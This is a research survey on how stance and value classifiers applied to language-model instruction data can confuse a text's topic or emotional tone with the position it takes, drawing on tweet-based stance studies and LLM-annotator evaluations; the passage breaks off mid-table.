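# Topic and tone confounds in stance and value classifiers applied to instruction data

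## What separates taking a position from discussing a subject or sounding emotional?

Instruction data are the examples developers use to fine-tune a language model to follow requests. Because a single collection can hold several hundred thousand examples, researchers who want to know which positions and values they contain usually label them with classifiers. A classifier meant to record the position a text takes may instead respond to its topic or emotional tone. Topic and tone can be confounds, meaning that they correlate with position in the data and a classifier can use them as substitutes for it.

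Instruction data come in two forms. Training on a prompt and answer pair makes the model more likely to give that answer to that prompt. A preference pair holds two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and training pushes the model toward the chosen one.

People label instruction data for stance and values because it seems to shape what a model later says on contested questions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama model on each of two public collections and tracked its answers about immigration. With WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, it rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Later training on preference pairs changed little, which they attribute to the chosen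 and rejected answers in the usual collections taking nearly the same positions. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) counted 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the fine-tuning set of the open model OLMo 3. Across eight policy issues, the stances in training data correlated with the models' own at r = 0.88. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited preference data for values and found a great deal about information seeking and very little about justice or rights. All of these figures depend on automatic labels.

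### Stance, target and tone

Stance is the position (for, against or neither) that a text takes toward a stated target, which can be a claim, policy, person or thing. It can't be judged without a target. Bhatia and colleagues discuss the prompt "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" An answer of "yes" supports the proposal but opposes immigration, so the correct label depends on which of the two is the target. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes a tweet that attacks Mitt Romney, where the target is Barack Obama. The tweet is negative, yet its author probably favours Obama. The annotator has to pick the likelier reading, because a person can dislike Romney without supporting his opponent.

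Stance requires a target, but sentiment, the positive or negative direction of tone, does not. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2020) represents sentiment as Sentiment(T), a function of the text T alone, and stance as Stance(T, U | G), which depends on the text or its author U, given a target G. For example, "I am happy" has a sentiment but no stance on anything in particular.

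Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, distinguishes stance, "how an individual would answer a proposition", from sentiment, "positive or negative emotional valence". His example, "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", expresses positive sentiment but opposes Trump. A classifier that took the positive sentiment for approval would wrongly label the sentence as supporting him.

In 1988, the linguists Biber and Finegan defined stance to include feelings as well as attitudes, judgments and commitment, a definition that *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) reproduces. Under this definition, an emotional reaction to a proposition is already a kind of stance. Burnham starts from the same definition but argues that an answer to a proposition need not contain any feeling. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026) reviewed 227 papers in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* and similarly conclude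 that stance requires a target but not emotion.

One compromise is to measure sentiment toward the target and ignore the mood of the text as a whole, an approach Burnham attributes to Bestvater and Monroe, in *Sentiment is Not Stance*, among others. It handles the Trump sentence well enough, since the happiness there is about his departure. Burnham objects that "I'm voting for Joe Biden" takes a clear position without any emotional cue. An enthusiast could have written it, or a dejected voter who saw Biden as the least bad option. Aldayel and Magdy add a tweet whose author is sad that Hillary Clinton lost, and they label its sentiment toward her negative and its stance favourable. That example is weaker because the sadness could be about the loss and not Clinton. Burnham's example avoids this problem, so it is the better reason to measure stance separately.

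How closely sentiment matches stance depends on the data. Aldayel and Magdy examined 4,063 tweets on five targets that were labelled for both stance and sentiment. Only about 35% of the tweets in favour of their target had positive sentiment. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.12. A sentiment score would be a poor substitute for stance on tweets like these, and anyone who checked would notice. The risk of mistaking sentiment for stance is greater where the association is strong, because the two then match most of the time.

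A text may also be mention-only, meaning that it discusses a contested subject without taking a position on it, as a neutral news item does. Confusing topic with stance does harm outside research too. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes systems that treat language an author only mentions as the author's own, and so suppress replies to hateful speech along with the speech itself.

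Some scholars doubt that neutral text exists. Aldayel and Magdy cite an argument from sociolinguistics that no stance is completely neutral, since people always place themselves somewhat for or against what they describe. Ceron and colleagues report that even experts find it hard to distinguish consistently between informational text and text that takes a position. A description of a country's tax system may pass as purely informational, but a slight change of emphasis turns it into a text about the system's failings. It still seems reasonable to keep a neutral category and accept that its edges are uncertain, because some cases are clear, such as the difference between a parliamentary timetable and a campaign leaflet.

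Stance can also be hard to judge without context, even for human annotators. Burnham treats stance detection as entailment, meaning that a text expresses a stance if a human reader would infer that the stance is most likely true. That inference depends on what the reader knows. In a widely used set of tweets about Donald Trump, Burnham found two that supported the television network Univision, with which Trump had quarrelled. Annotators labelled one as against Trump and the other as neutral, apparently because only some of them knew of the quarrel. A classifier that disagrees with a human label is therefore not always wrong.

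### Referring to a value and promoting it

Daffara and colleagues describe values as ideals that people pursue or cherish, such as freedom and equality. Value labels raise the same difficulty, because a label may mean that the text refers to the value or that it expresses commitment to it. A further question is value direction, which is whether the text promotes the value or works against it. For example, an answer that warns against mass surveillance in the name of security refers to security at length, but may well argue against giving it priority.

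In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) separated discussing a value from taking a position on it. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition and self-direction. One model estimated whether a Reddit post was relevant to a value. Where it gave a probability above 0.5, a second model estimated whether the post was for or against that value. They criticised earlier work for measuring only relevance. In their results, the forums most relevant to tradition include one for religion and one for atheism, which a label based only on relevance would group together.

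Other schemes make a similar distinction. In the ValueEval'24 task, as described in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), annotators mark whether a sentence shows a value as attained or constrained. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a language model score answers from −2 to +2, with positive scores for defending a value and negative scores for criticising it. Many value labels don't indicate a direction like this, so a reader told that a dataset is "high in security" needs to know which kind of label was used.

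### Two kinds of classifier

Most labels on instruction data come from either a fine-tuned encoder or an LLM annotator. An encoder is a fairly small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, which a final layer converts into a probability for each label. Developers fine-tune the model by training it further on examples that people have already labelled. Obi and colleagues, for instance, labelled 6,501 items of preference data by hand, trained the encoder RoBERTa on them, and then used it to label three full collections, the largest with 338,704 items. Burnham estimates that a new stance target needs at least roughly 1,000 to 2,000 balanced examples, and each further target may need its own model.

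An LLM annotator is a large language model that assigns labels by following written instructions, with no training for the particular task. Bhatia and colleagues gave GPT-4o the prompt, the answer and the topic, asked it to label the stance as support, neutral or oppose, and converted the model's probabilities for those three words into a distribution over stances. Two of the authors checked 100 cases and agreed with 92% of the classifications. Ceron and colleagues also chose prompted models to label political leaning, after fine-tuned encoders had performed poorly on their documents.

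Encoders and LLM annotators can pick up confounds in different ways, though the resulting shortcuts may look the same in their labels. An encoder learns whatever features separate the labels in its training examples, whether or not the people who labeled them had those features in mind. An LLM annotator has no such training set, so any shortcut it takes must come from its earlier training or from the wording of its instructions.

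### Five texts on assisted dying

Suppose the target claim is that the law should allow assisted dying for terminally ill adults. The table shows how three idealised classifiers would label five invented texts. The stance reader labels each text only by the position it takes. The topic reader labels anything about assisted dying "for", which could happen if nearly all its training texts on the subject came from campaigners for legalisation. The tone reader labels angry texts "against" and calm texts "neither".

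| Text | Stance reader | Topic reader | Tone reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For, calm.** Parliament should legalise assisted dying. Terminally ill adults can make this decision, and two doctors can confirm it. | for | for | neither |
| **For, angry.** Parliament should legalise assisted dying. It is a disgrace that cowardly ministers leave terminally ill adults to suffer. | for | for | against |
| **Against, calm.** Parliament should keep the ban on assisted dying. Terminally ill adults may feel pressure to ask, and two doctors may miss it. | against | for | neither |
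| **Against, angry.** Parliament should keep the ban on assisted dying. It is a disgrace that callous ministers would offer terminally ill adults a lethal dose. | against | for | against |
| **Mention-only.** Parliament will debate assisted dying in March. The bill covers terminally ill adults and requires two doctors to confirm each request. | neither | for | neither |

The topic reader labels both supporters correctly and the other three texts incorrectly. The tone reader is right only about the angry opponent and the news item. Each gets two labels out of five correct without any information about the position. Lexicon methods, which *Stay Tuned* lists among the established ways of estimating stance, resemble the tone reader because they add up fixed sentiment scores for the words in a text. "Disgrace" and "suffer" would count against assisted dying even when the author wants to legalise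 it.

### The confound as a formal condition

Write *f*(*x*, *g*) for the label that a classifier gives to text *x* on target *g*. Let *x*(*s*, *z*) be a text with stance *s* and some other property *z*, such as its topic or tone. The classifier is confounded by *z* if, for some stance *s* and two different values *z* and *z′*,

*f*(*x*(*s*, *z*), *g*) ≠ *f*(*x*(*s*, *z′*), *g*).

The stance stays fixed, but the label changes. This violates what Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call counterfactual invariance, the condition that changing an irrelevant property never alters the prediction. The tone reader fails when the calm supporter becomes angry, because its label changes from "neither" to "against". The topic reader's failure shows when the news item on assisted dying is compared with one on bus timetables. Both have the stance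 "neither" toward the target, but the topic reader labels the first one "for".

The definition requires changing *z* without changing *s*, which is easier in some texts than others. "Disgrace" expresses anger, but in the second text it also condemns the current law, so deleting it removes a little of the argument. Veitch and colleagues allow for this by including a part of the text that depends on both properties, and they leave the analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious. Strictly, then, a changed label is evidence of a confound only if a careful human would say the position stayed the same. Sets of matched texts make that judgement easier.

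Veitch and colleagues distinguish two ways an irrelevant property can come to predict a label. One is a common cause. If a protest forum supplies most of the opponents in a dataset, and its members tend to write angrily, anger will predict opposition throughout the data. The other is selection. A researcher who keeps only widely shared posts may lose most of the calm opposition because few people shared it. In both cases, a classifier can reduce its errors by using tone, and the ordinary training objective does not penalise this.

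An ordinary test does not reveal the problem either if its texts come from the same source as the training texts. For example, a test set might contain 500 texts that oppose assisted dying and 500 that only mention it. If 450 of the opposing texts are angry and 450 of the mention-only texts are calm, with the tone reversed in the other 100, the tone reader from the table gets only those 100 texts wrong and scores 90%. If each group were evenly split between angry and calm texts, it would score 50%.

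Neutral examples that are mostly off topic can inflate a stance classifier's accuracy. Ceron and colleagues put documents without political content and documents without an evident left or right stance into one "neutral" class, and found that the class was largely non-political. A classifier can separate most of such a class from the rest just by detecting whether a text is political. Their classifier also had to tell left from right, which is harder to do from topic alone, so the makeup of the neutral class does not show that it relied on topic. But a good score on "neutral" is weak evidence that a classifier recognizes political texts that take no side.

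A model may not use every correlation in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests which ones models use in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a standard training set, the word "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86, but this alone doesn't show whether a model trained on that set relies on the word. Ravuru and Srivastava looked at examples that contain a cue but whose correct label is not the one the cue usually accompanies. A model that relies on the cue will still predict the usual label at a raised rate in these examples. They then had a language model remove the cue while preserving the meaning, and measured whether the prediction changed. By this test, the encoder BERT relied on nine of ten candidate cues. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied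 on six and was unaffected by cues for contradiction that BERT used.

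## How accurate can a stance classifier be without reading the position?

Before anyone used a stance classifier to audit instruction data, researchers had measured how accurate one could be using only topic and tone. The main studies date from 2016 to 2023 and mostly use tweets. They all withhold something a classifier should need and measure how well it still scores.

### Sentiment in place of stance

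Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, tested how well a perfect sentiment analyser could predict stance. They used their dataset from SemEval-2016, a competition in which 19 teams built stance classifiers for the same tweets. The dataset contains 4,163 tweets on five targets: atheism, the claim that climate change is a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. Normally at least eight crowdworkers judged each tweet's stance. A few months later, at least five judged whether its language was positive or negative, this time without seeing the target.

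The experiment used these human sentiment labels, so errors from sentiment software could not affect the results. For each target, Mohammad and colleagues kept whichever of two rules scored higher. One rule labelled positive tweets "favour" and negative tweets "against", and the other did the reverse. Both labelled tweets with no clear sentiment "neither".

They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and averaged it over "favour" and "against". The table's first column gives the mean of this average across the five targets, and the second gives the average computed on all the test tweets pooled together.

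| Method | Mean over targets | Tweets pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Commonest stance on each target | 40.1 | 65.2 |
| Correct sentiment, better rule | 53.1 | 57.2 |
| Correct sentiment, plus whom the opinion is about | 56.1 | 59.6 |
| Winner of the competition | 56.0 | 67.8 |
| Classifier trained on short word and character sequences | 58.0 | 69.0 |

The sentiment scores are an upper bound because people supplied the sentiment labels and the researchers used the correct stances to pick the rule for each target. A working system would rely on a sentiment analyser that makes mistakes, and it would have to choose the rule for each target in advance.

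However, the bound only covers rules that assign opposite stances to positive and negative tweets. Giving every tweet the most common stance on its target scores 65.2 on the pooled tweets, well above 57.2. Like the topic reader in the assisted dying example, this method ignores what the tweet says. It does well because 73% of the test tweets on atheism oppose it, while 73% of those on climate change agree that it is a real concern. It does worse on the mean over targets, because it scores zero on the less common stance for each target. Reporting only the pooled figure can therefore make a classifier that uses nothing but the topic look reasonably accurate.

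The sentiment method scored 65.8 on atheism and 62.2 on Clinton, but 41.3 on abortion, barely above the fixed guess, and 34.3 on climate change, below it. Part of the difficulty was that roughly a third of the tweets express an opinion about something other than the target, like the attack on Romney with Obama as the target. The method's mean score was 30.0 on those tweets and 61.0 on tweets whose opinion was about the target itself.

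They also added scores from sentiment word lists to their own trained classifier. This lowered its stance score slightly, from 58.0 to 56.4, but raised its score at predicting sentiment from 70.2 to 76.4. So sentiment carried some information about stance, but apparently little that the classifier did not already get from the words.

In their 2020 survey, Aldayel and Magdy counted how often sentiment and stance agree in this dataset. Among the tweets on atheism, 60% are positive and 63% oppose atheism, presumably because many opponents were writing warmly about religion ("#Godswill" was one of the hashtags used to find them). On climate change, 50% of the tweets are negative and 59% support the claim that it is a real concern.

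The earlier study by Aldayel and Magdy (2019), *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, added 6,324 replies on antisemitism, gender, immigration and LGBTQ topics. More than half of the supportive tweets were negative in both datasets (56% and 54%). Tweets that were both supportive and positive made up only 8.9% of the SemEval data and 4% of the new data. On LGBTQ topics, 30% of the replies were negative but only 7% expressed opposition, so counting negative replies as opposition would have overstated it about fourfold.

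A trained classifier could still use sentiment despite these counts, because it can learn that positive language goes with opposition on atheism and with support on other targets. Pooling targets with opposite patterns also weakens the overall association measured. This may partly explain why the survey found such a weak association, even though sentiment alone scored above 60 on three of the five targets.

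### Leaving out the target

Early results suggested that a classifier might detect stance reasonably well without seeing the target, even though stance requires one. In a 2017 competition on rumours, systems without the target reached an accuracy of 0.74, 0.004 below the best system that had it. Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *Stance Detection Benchmark*, found that simple changes to the input sharply reduced their stance models' performance, and suspected biases in the datasets.

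*tWT–WT* (Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly, 2021) compared classifiers with and without the target on six collections of tweets. The largest, WT-WT ("will they, won't they"), has 51,284 examples about five company mergers, four in healthcare and one in entertainment. A tweet can support the claim that a merger will happen, refute it, merely comment on it or be unrelated. Kaushal and colleagues trained a BERT model on three of the healthcare mergers and tested it on the fourth, rotating through all four. One version received both the tweet and the target, while a target-blind baseline received only the tweet.

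The versions with and without the target both averaged 0.720 on macro F1 (F1 averaged over all the labels, on a scale from 0 to 1). Human experts averaged 0.736, and the target-blind baseline beat them on two of the four mergers. Random guessing scored 0.230. Adding the target didn't improve the average, probably because only about 2% of the tweets had different labels for different targets, so a classifier rarely needed more than one answer per tweet. One of these tweets reported that the Aetna-Humana deal was still probable and the Anthem-Cigna deal unlikely, which supports the first merger and refutes the second.

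On the other five collections, the target-blind baseline was right more than two thirds of the time:

| Dataset | Accuracy, no target | Accuracy, with target | Accuracy, always the commonest label | Macro F1, no target | Macro F1, with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | 0.708 | 0.738 | 0.572 | 0.675 | 0.695 |
| Pairs of US politicians | 0.675 | 0.691 | 0.419 | 0.654 | 0.657 |
| Rumours, 2017 | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.742 | 0.543 | 0.543 |
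| Rumours, 2019 | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.808 | 0.577 | 0.604 |
| Encryption debate | 0.916 | 0.907 | 0.863 | 0.778 | 0.755 |

The accuracy figures are less impressive when compared with the fourth column. On the encryption tweets, accuracy is 0.916, but giving every tweet the same label would score 0.863. Macro F1 is a better measure for the imbalanced datasets, and on it the target-blind baseline still scores far above a constant guess and within 0.03 of the version with the target.

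A target-blind baseline still reads the text. If a tweet reports that a judge has blocked a merger, the classifier can infer the position from the tweet, which often names the companies too. High scores without the target therefore show that a dataset doesn't test whether a classifier relates the text to the target. They don't show whether the classifier used irrelevant cues. Kaushal and colleagues looked for signs of such cues in the data.

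Some words in the healthcare tweets were associated with particular labels. "Block" appeared in 21.8% of the refuting tweets, "billion" in 26.2% of the supporting ones and "healthcare" in 11.8% of the commenting ones. In the 2019 rumour data, more than 75% of replies that queried a rumour contained a question mark, compared with 11% of other replies.

Sentiment also differed by label. A model trained on film reviews gave supporting tweets in WT-WT a mean score of 0.237 and refuting tweets 0.657, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. The other two labels averaged about 0.49. Supporting tweets would be expected to score higher than refuting ones, so perhaps the model scored business news inaccurately or the two figures are swapped in the paper. A classifier could exploit the gap whichever label scored higher.

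The apparent shortcuts transferred poorly. When Kaushal and colleagues trained on all four healthcare mergers and tested on the entertainment merger, the target-blind baseline fell to 0.347 and the version with the target fell to 0.433.

To remove the cues, they built a larger dataset, tWT-WT, with 111,596 examples from the same tweets. They first gave every merger a negated target, so a tweet that supports a merger also appears as a tweet that refutes its negation. The tweet's sentiment then no longer predicts which of the two labels is right. They also paired tweets about one merger with a different merger and labelled the new pairs "unrelated", so the same words appear under several labels. Finally, they copied half of the commenting examples and three quarters of the unrelated ones to the negated targets to balance the dataset.

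On tWT-WT, the target-blind baseline averaged 0.264, close to the 0.222 of random guessing, while BERT with the target averaged 0.510. The baseline was bound to score poorly, because a classifier that sees only the tweet can't give the same tweet two different labels. Its score confirms that the dataset prevents classifiers from succeeding without the target, but doesn't show how much of the original 0.720 came from superficial cues. The fall from 0.720 to 0.510 for BERT with the target is more informative, because that model had the information it needed to answer correctly. Even so, about half of the examples are "unrelated", and a classifier could get many of those right by checking whether the tweet names the companies in the target, which is a test of topic and gives little evidence that the classifier can recognise a position.

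### Replies that make sense alone

Some texts reveal their stance even to a reader who hasn't seen the target. Kaushal and colleagues nonetheless treated success without the target as a sign of bias in the data. *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (2022) likewise treated predicting the label from the text alone as a shortcut to be reduced.

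Li and Scarton (2023), in *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, studied Twitter replies to rumours from the 2019 dataset. Two annotators read each reply without the tweet it answered, guessed its stance and said whether they would need the original tweet to be sure. If the guess was wrong, Li and Scarton counted the reply as needing the original tweet. Annotators could judge 51% of the denials in the validation set and 72% of those in the test set from the reply alone. Many of these said something like "Fake news" or "This is false". The shares were lower for queries (40% and 30%) and supporting replies (29% and 13%), and none of the sampled comments could be judged from the reply alone. The annotators agreed with each other on 72.5% of the replies, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

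Replies whose stance is clear without the target explain much of the target-blind success. Li and Scarton's target-blind model scored 0.749 on these replies and 0.346 on those that need the target, using an F-score that gives extra weight to support and denial. For denials, the scores were 0.894 and 0.206. Labeling "This is false" as a denial is correct, and a researcher who deleted all such replies to remove a bias would be deleting ordinary conversation.

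More worryingly, the same encoder scored only 0.329 on the replies that need the original tweet when it was given both tweets, slightly worse than when it was given the reply alone. When Li and Scarton blanked out the original tweet, 69.9% of the model's labels stayed the same among denials that can't be judged without it. When they replaced it with a tweet about a different rumour, 82.9% stayed the same. For supporting replies that can't be judged without the original tweet, the figures were 40.3% and 54.1%, so the model made some use of it there.

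A prompted LLaMA model depended more on the original tweet, scoring 0.419 overall with it and 0.256 without it. Current evaluations of prompted models, such as *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026), supply both the text and the target and define text that only gives information as neutral. Supplying the target addresses its absence, but tone may still affect the results, since *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) reports that language models also rely on sentiment when they judge stance.

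### When is a correlation spurious?

A report that a court has blocked a merger is a good reason to think the merger won't happen. The word "block" in the merger tweets is therefore not clearly a spurious cue, meaning one that predicts the label without being a proper reason for it. Researchers disagree about which cues count as spurious.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language understanding task is spurious. "Amazing" usually signals a positive film review, but negation or sarcasm can reverse it, so a competent reader wouldn't decide on that word alone. They say that in a dataset that properly tests understanding, all labels should be equally likely given any single word. However, they accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants accurate labels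 for film reviews.

They also show why large datasets nearly always fail this standard. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and that whoever assembles the data rejects a negative example containing a certain word with probability *r*. Among the examples that remain with that word, the share of positive ones is

P(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.1 this comes to 52.6%. In a sample of 100 examples with the word, that is too close to 50% to distinguish from chance. In a sample of 10,000, it is more than five standard errors above 50%. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

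In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies with a toy model of restaurant reviews. Each sentence has a food, a linking phrase and a description, as in "the pizza was delicious". Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of that tendency. A sentence about pizza is then positive with probability (1 + α)/2, or 80% when α is 0.6. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a given sentence does not change whether it is positive, so Eisenstein regards the correlation between food and sentiment as spurious in the causal sense.

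"Delicious" also correlates with positive reviews, but in this case changing the word to "disappointing" does reverse the sentiment. Its correlation vanishes only if favourable descriptions are as common in bad reviews, where a negation reverses them ("wasn't delicious"), as in good ones. The linking phrase stops predicting sentiment only if negation is equally common in good and bad reviews. Both conditions hold only when exactly half of the good reviews and half of the bad ones use negation. Neither the description nor the linking phrase then predicts sentiment by itself, yet changing either one still reverses the meaning. So neither the presence nor the absence of a correlation shows whether a word affects the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that identifying a spurious word requires knowledge of the task as well as label counts.

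Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, ask how likely the label is to change if a feature changes, and how likely the feature is to produce the label when added to a text. A film director's name neither changes nor produces the label, so a good classifier should ignore it. The word "not" often changes the label but can't settle it alone, so a good classifier has to use it with the rest of the sentence.

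This seems the most sensible approach for stance. In the merger tweets, "healthcare" is like the director's name, while "block" is like "not", because a court may also block an attempt to stop a merger. A classifier needs topic to tell whether a text is about the target, but should not use it to choose between "for" and "against". Tone is harder to categorize because its relevance depends on what the emotion is about. Anger at a proposal is evidence of opposition to it, but anger at the state of the roads in a text about assisted dying is irrelevant.

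Gardner and colleagues' standard is still valuable for test data, where the aim is to find out whether a classifier can do without easy cues. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, point out a problem with applying it to training data. Balancing single words leaves pairs of words that predict the label, and balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. Their example is a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, so neither input predicts the output alone, but together they determine it. The supporting and refuting examples in tWT-WT are similar. Neither the tweet nor the choice between a merger and its negation reveals the label alone, but the combination does, so balancing the combinations too would remove the stance information the classifier is meant to learn.

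Schwartz and Stanovsky also defend some default assumptions, since people rely on them whenever a text leaves things unsaid. Such defaults are reasonable in conversation but riskier when counting stances in a dataset. If a classifier assumes the usual stance for a topic whenever a text is vague, its errors will all favor that stance, and a larger sample will not cancel them out. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather have a model abstain when the context is insufficient, which is better for counting stances.

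Eisenstein adds that correlations that depend on who wrote what are the most worrying in practice, because they change from one source of text to another. For example, how often people praise pizza varies between sources, while the meaning of "delicious" hardly changes. The drop on the entertainment merger is consistent with this, although that test also differed from the healthcare ones in other ways. A stance classifier trained on tweets may have learned patterns in who tweets and in what mood, and there is little reason to expect those patterns to hold in a chatbot's answers.

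## Do language models used as annotators confuse tone and topic with stance?

An LLM annotator could associate anger with opposition, or a subject with one side of a debate, because these associations are common in its training text. Studies from 2024 to 2026 clearly show that models often label a text as taking a position on a subject it merely discusses. The evidence on tone is weaker because these studies mostly compare existing texts, which differ in many ways besides tone.

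### Stance labels on positive and negative texts

In *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, first posted in 2024, Li, Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 2 (the 70-billion-parameter chat version) and GPT-3.5 Turbo on three datasets: SemEval-2016 (tweets), P-Stance (tweets about Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump) and VAST (texts on a wide range of topics). They split each dataset by sentiment, using human labels for SemEval-2016 and GPT-4's labels for the other two. When the models erred, they tended to label positive texts "favour" and negative texts "against".

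Their measure of this bias uses recall, the share of texts with a given stance that the model labels correctly. For the texts with sentiment *s*, let *R*ᵢ be the recall on stance label *i* and *R̄* the mean recall over all *K* labels. The spread of recall is its standard deviation,

spread(*s*) = √[ (1/*K*) Σᵢ (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² ],

and the bias score is the average of this spread over positive, neutral and negative texts. A score of 0 means that, within each sentiment group, the model finds every stance equally often. The table gives the bias score in percentage points, with F1 in brackets.

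| Model and prompt | SemEval-2016 | P-Stance | VAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, plain instruction | 17.8 (60.1) | 23.4 (79.9) | 16.9 (68.4) |
| Llama 2, warning about sentiment | 19.2 (63.6) | 24.9 (78.9) | 19.6 (68.7) |
| Llama 2, four worked examples | 27.5 (58.7) | 22.8 (80.8) | 22.6 (67.1) |
| GPT-3.5, plain instruction | 27.1 (52.8) | 23.7 (81.6) | 28.7 (49.9) |
| GPT-3.5, warning about sentiment | 23.8 (51.8) | 23.5 (81.5) | 30.5 (48.7) |
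| GPT-3.5, four worked examples | 18.1 (67.6) | 22.8 (80.9) | 16.3 (69.9) |

Li and colleagues warned the model that a sentence's sentiment may differ from its author's attitude, and told it to "avoid directly using emotion as the only basis for judging the attitude". With this warning, the bias score rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in two. They concluded that prompting doesn't reduce the bias, and trained a separate calibration network to correct the labels. Their conclusion seems right for the warning but too strong for the worked examples, which included written reasoning. With these examples, GPT-3.5's bias score fell sharply on two datasets and its F1 rose by 15 and 20 points. But the same approach raised Llama 2's bias score on two datasets, so it isn't a reliable fix either.

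The bias score reflects more than the effect of tone, so a classifier that ignores tone can score higher than one that tone affects. A classifier that ignores tone but rarely uses the label "neither" might have a recall of 90% on "for" and "against" and 30% on "neither" in every sentiment group. Its bias score would be 28.3. A classifier that tone does affect might have a recall of 90% on "for", 50% on "against" and 70% on "neither" for positive texts, 50%, 90% and 70% for negative texts, and 70% on all three labels for neutral texts. Its bias score would be only 10.9.

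The results by sentiment suggest that this is a real problem. On SemEval-2016, Llama 2's spread was 23.7 for texts with neutral sentiment, 22.2 for positive texts and 7.6 for negative ones. Neutral texts have little tone to mislead a model, so the spread there probably has another cause. The results on P-Stance and VAST are more consistent with tone misleading the models, since both models had a spread of 30 to 36 on positive texts and 6 to 23 on neutral ones.

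Li and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.40 between the bias score and F1 across 97 sets of results. Uneven recall tends to lower F1 whatever its cause, so the correlation adds little evidence. The direction of the errors is better evidence, but a cheerful tweet may oppose its target by praising a rival. A model could get such a tweet wrong because it requires an extra inference, rather than because the cheerfulness misled it.

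### A usual side for each topic

Li and colleagues also calculated the spread of recall for each target. They interpret uneven recall as a preference, in which a model's associations with a person or topic affect its labels. Both models' recall was more uneven for Trump (15.8 for Llama 2 and 10.9 for GPT-3.5) than for Biden (2.7 and 0.5). Telling the models to judge only the text and leave out any attitude of their own lowered the average spread in five of six comparisons, but never by more than 3 points. A small spread doesn't guarantee good labels. On atheism, GPT-3.5 had a spread of just 5.8 but an F1 of only 27.5.

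*A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models assume a usual side. The researchers tested ten models on about 25,000 sentences on eight controversial topics. Crowdworkers had labelled each sentence as an argument for, an argument against or no argument. Before the researchers combined answers from several prompts, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate model, at 78.0%. They examined the errors of GPT-5.2, the open model gpt-oss-120b and a version of Llama 3.3 fine-tuned with DeepSeek-R1.

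On all eight topics, the models' most common error was to label a neutral sentence as an argument, partly because more than half of the sentences are neutral. The side they chose is more informative, because it varied by topic. On the death penalty, abortion, gun control, cloning, school uniforms and nuclear energy, the most common error was to label neutral sentences "against", which accounted for 43.2% of all errors on the death penalty. On marijuana legalisation and the minimum wage, it was to label them "for".

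Pietroń and colleagues looked more closely at how gpt-oss-120b labelled sentences about the death penalty. When the model mistook a neutral sentence for an argument, it chose "against" two thirds of the time. Arguments for the death penalty made up 37.7% of its errors and arguments against it 21.2%, even though the corpus has only 457 arguments for and 1,111 against. The model was therefore about four times as likely to mislabel an argument for the death penalty as one against it. This pattern resembles that of the topic reader in the assisted dying example, except that gpt-oss-120b still labelled most sentences correctly.

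Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the original labels. One sentence labelled "no argument" reports that the defects the Supreme Court found in death-penalty laws in the early 1970s remain largely unaltered. Many readers would take that as criticism. Pietroń and colleagues had an annotator re-examine the 442 abortion sentences on which GPT-5.2, with one of the prompts, differed from the original labels. The annotator sided with the model on 87 (about a fifth), nearly all of them borderline cases. Because the check covered only disagreements, it could only lower the model's error count.

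### Neutral posts labelled as taking a position

Competition results show that newer models also have trouble with neutral text. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which thirty teams submitted systems to label Arabic tweets "favour", "against" or "none". One track used women driving, a target related to one in the training data, and the other used two unrelated targets, electric cars and a three-term school year.

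The organisers ranked systems by F1 averaged over "favour" and "against", and also published the average over all three labels. The F1 on "none" is therefore three times the second average minus twice the first. The table includes the two leading teams in each track and the strongest baseline.

| Target | System | F1, two labels | F1, three labels | F1 on "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women driving | JLShen: vote among six models, with GPT-5.6 and Claude models among them | 0.899 | 0.665 | 0.20 |
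| Women driving | ZHR: Gemma 4 with retrieved examples, plus fine-tuned ALLaM and Qwen 2.5 | 0.896 | 0.686 | 0.27 |
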